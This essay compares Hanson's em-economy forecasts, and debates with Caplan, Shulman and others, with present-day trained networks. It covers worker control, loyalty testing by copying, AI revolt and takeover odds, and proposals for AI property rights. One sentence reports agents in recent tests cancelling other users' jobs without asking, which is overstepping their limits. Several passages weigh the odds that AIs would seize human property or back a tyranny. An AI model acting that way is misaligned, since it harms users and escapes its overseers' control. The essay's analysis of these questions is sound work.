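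Caplan replied on Econlib that research on motivating workers covers people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they worked fast for fear of execution. Slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats, which Caplan attributed to poor information. An owner who set a high quota without knowing what each slave could do would punish too many of them. Em owners would know much more, so he expected them to rely heavily on threats.

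To test how much of the book depended on this dispute, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from 90 percent to 80. Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan picked and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption about robot-like workers, and without those six the figure would be 31 percent.

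Hanson has the better evidence about ems, although nobody has studied workers whom an owner can copy, test to destruction and restart. An employer has to copy the whole person, so if curiosity, pride and ambition help to make someone good at complex work, choosing people mainly for docility will produce less skilled workers. Hanson also noted in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first ems would therefore be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless people were killed to be scanned.

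Neither point protects a trained network. There is no volunteer to bargain with, and a developer who wants an obedient expert can train for skill and obedience separately and keep adjusting the mix, instead of finding one. Caplan's five-page test describes ems that own nothing, belong to their owners' teams instead of clans, and identify with their owners' interests. Companies use instances of trained networks in much the same way today. In a summary on Econlib, Caplan predicted that ems and other AIs would differ only modestly, because employers would emulate robot-like people. He may have been right about the workers, though nobody had to choose them from among humans.

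Developers are trying to build something like the docile workforce Caplan describes, but the networks they have built don't always do what their owners want. Some agents in recent tests cancelled other users' jobs without asking.

Alexander's forecast was even bleaker than Caplan's. He expected employers to use drugs and brain tweaks until ems thought only about the task in hand. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that human habits usually have a use at work. Breaks improve output even for motivated workers, a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, and love helps people form and keep relationships. A neural network doesn't need breaks, but it still has to find hidden problems. In Epoch AI's tests, models tended to settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings, as Hanson might expect of a worker whose mind never wanders.

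### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would push selection further, favouring superorganisms, which are groups of related ems whose members are each willing to be deleted for the sake of the group. These groups would gain from short-lived copies in the ways Hanson described, and could also run thousands of training experiments and delete the failures. Owners who spent money improving an em could then recover the cost without patents, because a united group would not undercut itself by making too many copies.

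A superorganism could also ensure its members' loyalty. It could save an em in a particular state, test how copies behaved in staged situations, and then fill an organisation with copies of that state. Each copy would work briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so its values would have no time to drift.

Shulman thought this would transform politics. Copies of one saved emulation could staff an army, a police force and a civil service, even with one official for every resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, or create a permanent tyranny. Two rival countries could police a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, and reset them regularly so that neither side learned the other's secrets. A country of superorganisms might also start a war that would destroy 90 percent of its members, because it could replace them afterwards.

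In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that people share values closely in teams and firms, but much less in nations, because keeping values aligned takes a lot of effort. Copies that have adapted to different jobs are hard to merge back into one mind, and one em that is fairly good at everything will lose to specialists. He thought ems could get most of the same gains from property and contracts. For example, an em could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for itself. He also pointed out that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly.

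Developers of trained networks now routinely use Shulman's method for producing trusted workers. They test a model in staged situations, then release fixed weights from which every instance starts. They don't have to find people who are willing to be deleted. Shulman had anticipated uses beyond emulations, since the abstract of his talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, covers intelligent software in general.

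Yet copies of one network don't form a superorganism, because they share a disposition to serve whoever instructs them, so copies with different users have different aims. In the agent-team experiments, even copies with a common aim neglected problems that each thought belonged to another, which supports Hanson's point about coordination. His point about specialists is weaker, because developers can train one network for many jobs. Shulman's argument about tyranny applies best to networks, because the tyranny he fears requires only that one government or company instruct all the copies, and a ruler would not have to wait for selection to produce a loyal bureaucracy.

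### Why short people don't revolt

In a 1994 paper, Hanson answered the worry that uploads might seize everything by asking, "What if short people revolt tonight, and kill all the tall people?" He argued that short people don't do this because they know blond people might be killed next, and because they live among tall people, some of whom are close friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, and slaves have risen against their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He warned that treating them as property might be especially unwise, and a footnote extends the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

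Caplan thought the speed of em life defeated this argument. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he wrote, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 percent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. If ems lived through a thousand years in each calendar year and a generation lasted thirty, there would be 33 generations and a 15 percent risk, which is still alarming. Hanson answered that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and could give few guarantees. After a public debate that October, he wrote in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at no more than 30 percent.

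Hanson's point about friendship is hard to apply to trained networks. Millions of people talk to them every day, and some become attached to them. But an instance that closes when a conversation ends has no lasting friends to protect, and its warmth may only be a style it learned. The fear of being next would work on any agent that has something to lose and can't be sure it will be spared, even one without friends.

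Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026) develops this into a proposal. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could take it by changing the constitution. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He argues that AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and would have to weigh that against starting a risky war.

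Assadi also thinks property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If AIs can keep their wages, a company recovers its training costs only if its AIs want to repay them.

His argument fails if a single AI far outstrips everyone else, if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights, or if they agree to respect only each other's property. He considers these outcomes unlikely if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually, and estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of the runaway software progress that could produce a single dominant AI. He also says that denying AIs all rights would make conflict between AIs and humans more likely by giving AIs a common cause.

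Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a similar proposal with a different argument. They argue that current law traps humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, so that the two sides can build up many small trades. The invented payoffs below illustrate why that might help. In each pair, the humans' payoff comes first and the AIs' second.

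| What happens | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Only humans attack | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only AIs attack | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, attacking gains a point whatever the other side does. With trade, keeping the peace is better if the other side does too, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. In this example, then, the rights help only if each side trusts the other to use them. The gain also depends on humans having something to sell. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas his own argument relies on AIs fearing for their own property, even if human labour is worthless.

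Companies now own trained networks outright, which is the arrangement Hanson warned against. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says that keeping it for highly capable AI probably makes catastrophe more likely. But most instances of these networks don't last long enough to own anything. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host Daniel Filan suggests that property rights may start to make sense once AIs have desires that persist across many transactions.

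A further difficulty for Hanson's argument is that most AI work comes from copies of a few models. Short people hesitate to start a massacre because nobody can tell where it would stop, but copies of one network share the same weights, so it is clear who belongs to their group. If most AIs belonged to two or three of these groups, each group might have little to fear from the precedent. Present-day copies don't seem to act as a group, but the argument would be stronger in a world with many different models.

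### How human trained networks are

The case for integration would be stronger if networks' values were close to human ones. Researchers often measure values with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values, such as security, power and self-direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and concluded that models' values differ from human ones. Models' answers swung on matters of opinion but changed little when researchers tried to correct them. The human respondents also varied widely, and the study sorted them into five types. "Quiet Conformists", who had subdued scores on all ten values, made up 24.4 percent of respondents, and "Dynamic Challengers", who scored high in power and stimulation, about 10.5 percent.

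People also express values less clearly than models do. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, 35.9 percent of the human ones expressed none of Schwartz's ten values, against 2.6 percent of the models'. When Gemini labelled them, the figures were 4.8 and 0.1 percent. The exact percentages mean little because they depend so much on the labeller, but the gap was large and in the same direction with both. Models seem to state common values more openly than people do, which may make them sound more principled than the average person.

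That may explain why Assadi thinks leading models' values are much closer to his own than the average human's are, and why no politician's moral reasoning sounds as good to him as Claude's. He is judging what the models say, and developers train models to say things people approve of.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found that models instructed to hold particular human values fill in questionnaires much as people with those values do. The researchers make no claim about what goes on inside the models, and they warn that the wording of the instruction may matter a lot. If a customer can change a worker's apparent values with a paragraph of text, the values instilled by training are a poor guide to how that worker will behave for someone else. An em, by contrast, would keep its own values even if it pretended to share its employer's.

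The newsletter *AI #153* noted in 2026 that language models still show the standard human biases. Taken together, the evidence suggests that networks talk like people and share some of their habits of judgement, but lack the stable personal character that Hanson assumes in his integration argument.

### Love, religion and status

If someone negotiates well and also needs a happy marriage, her em copies will need one too, and a clan that wants her skill has to provide for it. Hanson could therefore predict a good deal about em families from what is known of human ones, and Caplan was too dismissive in thinking it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion. A neural network can write a love letter or act as a devoted companion, but its work doesn't suffer if nobody loves it. People may still feel a one-sided love for a network, and companies can sell that experience.

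Hanson's forecast about religion holds up less well. He thought industry had made people rich enough to move from farmers' conservative values towards foragers' liberal ones. Ems would live near subsistence, so the same reasoning would push them back towards farmers' values and, presumably, towards religion. An instance of a language model has no income, so poverty can't change its outlook. It can write a sermon for any faith or an argument for atheism, depending on what its user asks for.

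Hanson expected owners of complex workers to motivate them with status as well as money, and expected clans to care how others saw them. Status still plays a part with neural networks, but it mostly belongs to the companies that develop them. Developers reward a network by adjusting its weights, so they need not offer it status. But developers do compete fiercely for rank on public leaderboards, and if users imitate more successful users, a high reputation brings a model more copies. This is closer to rivalry between brands than to the speed classes Hanson imagined, since the copies have no need to care which model ranks first.
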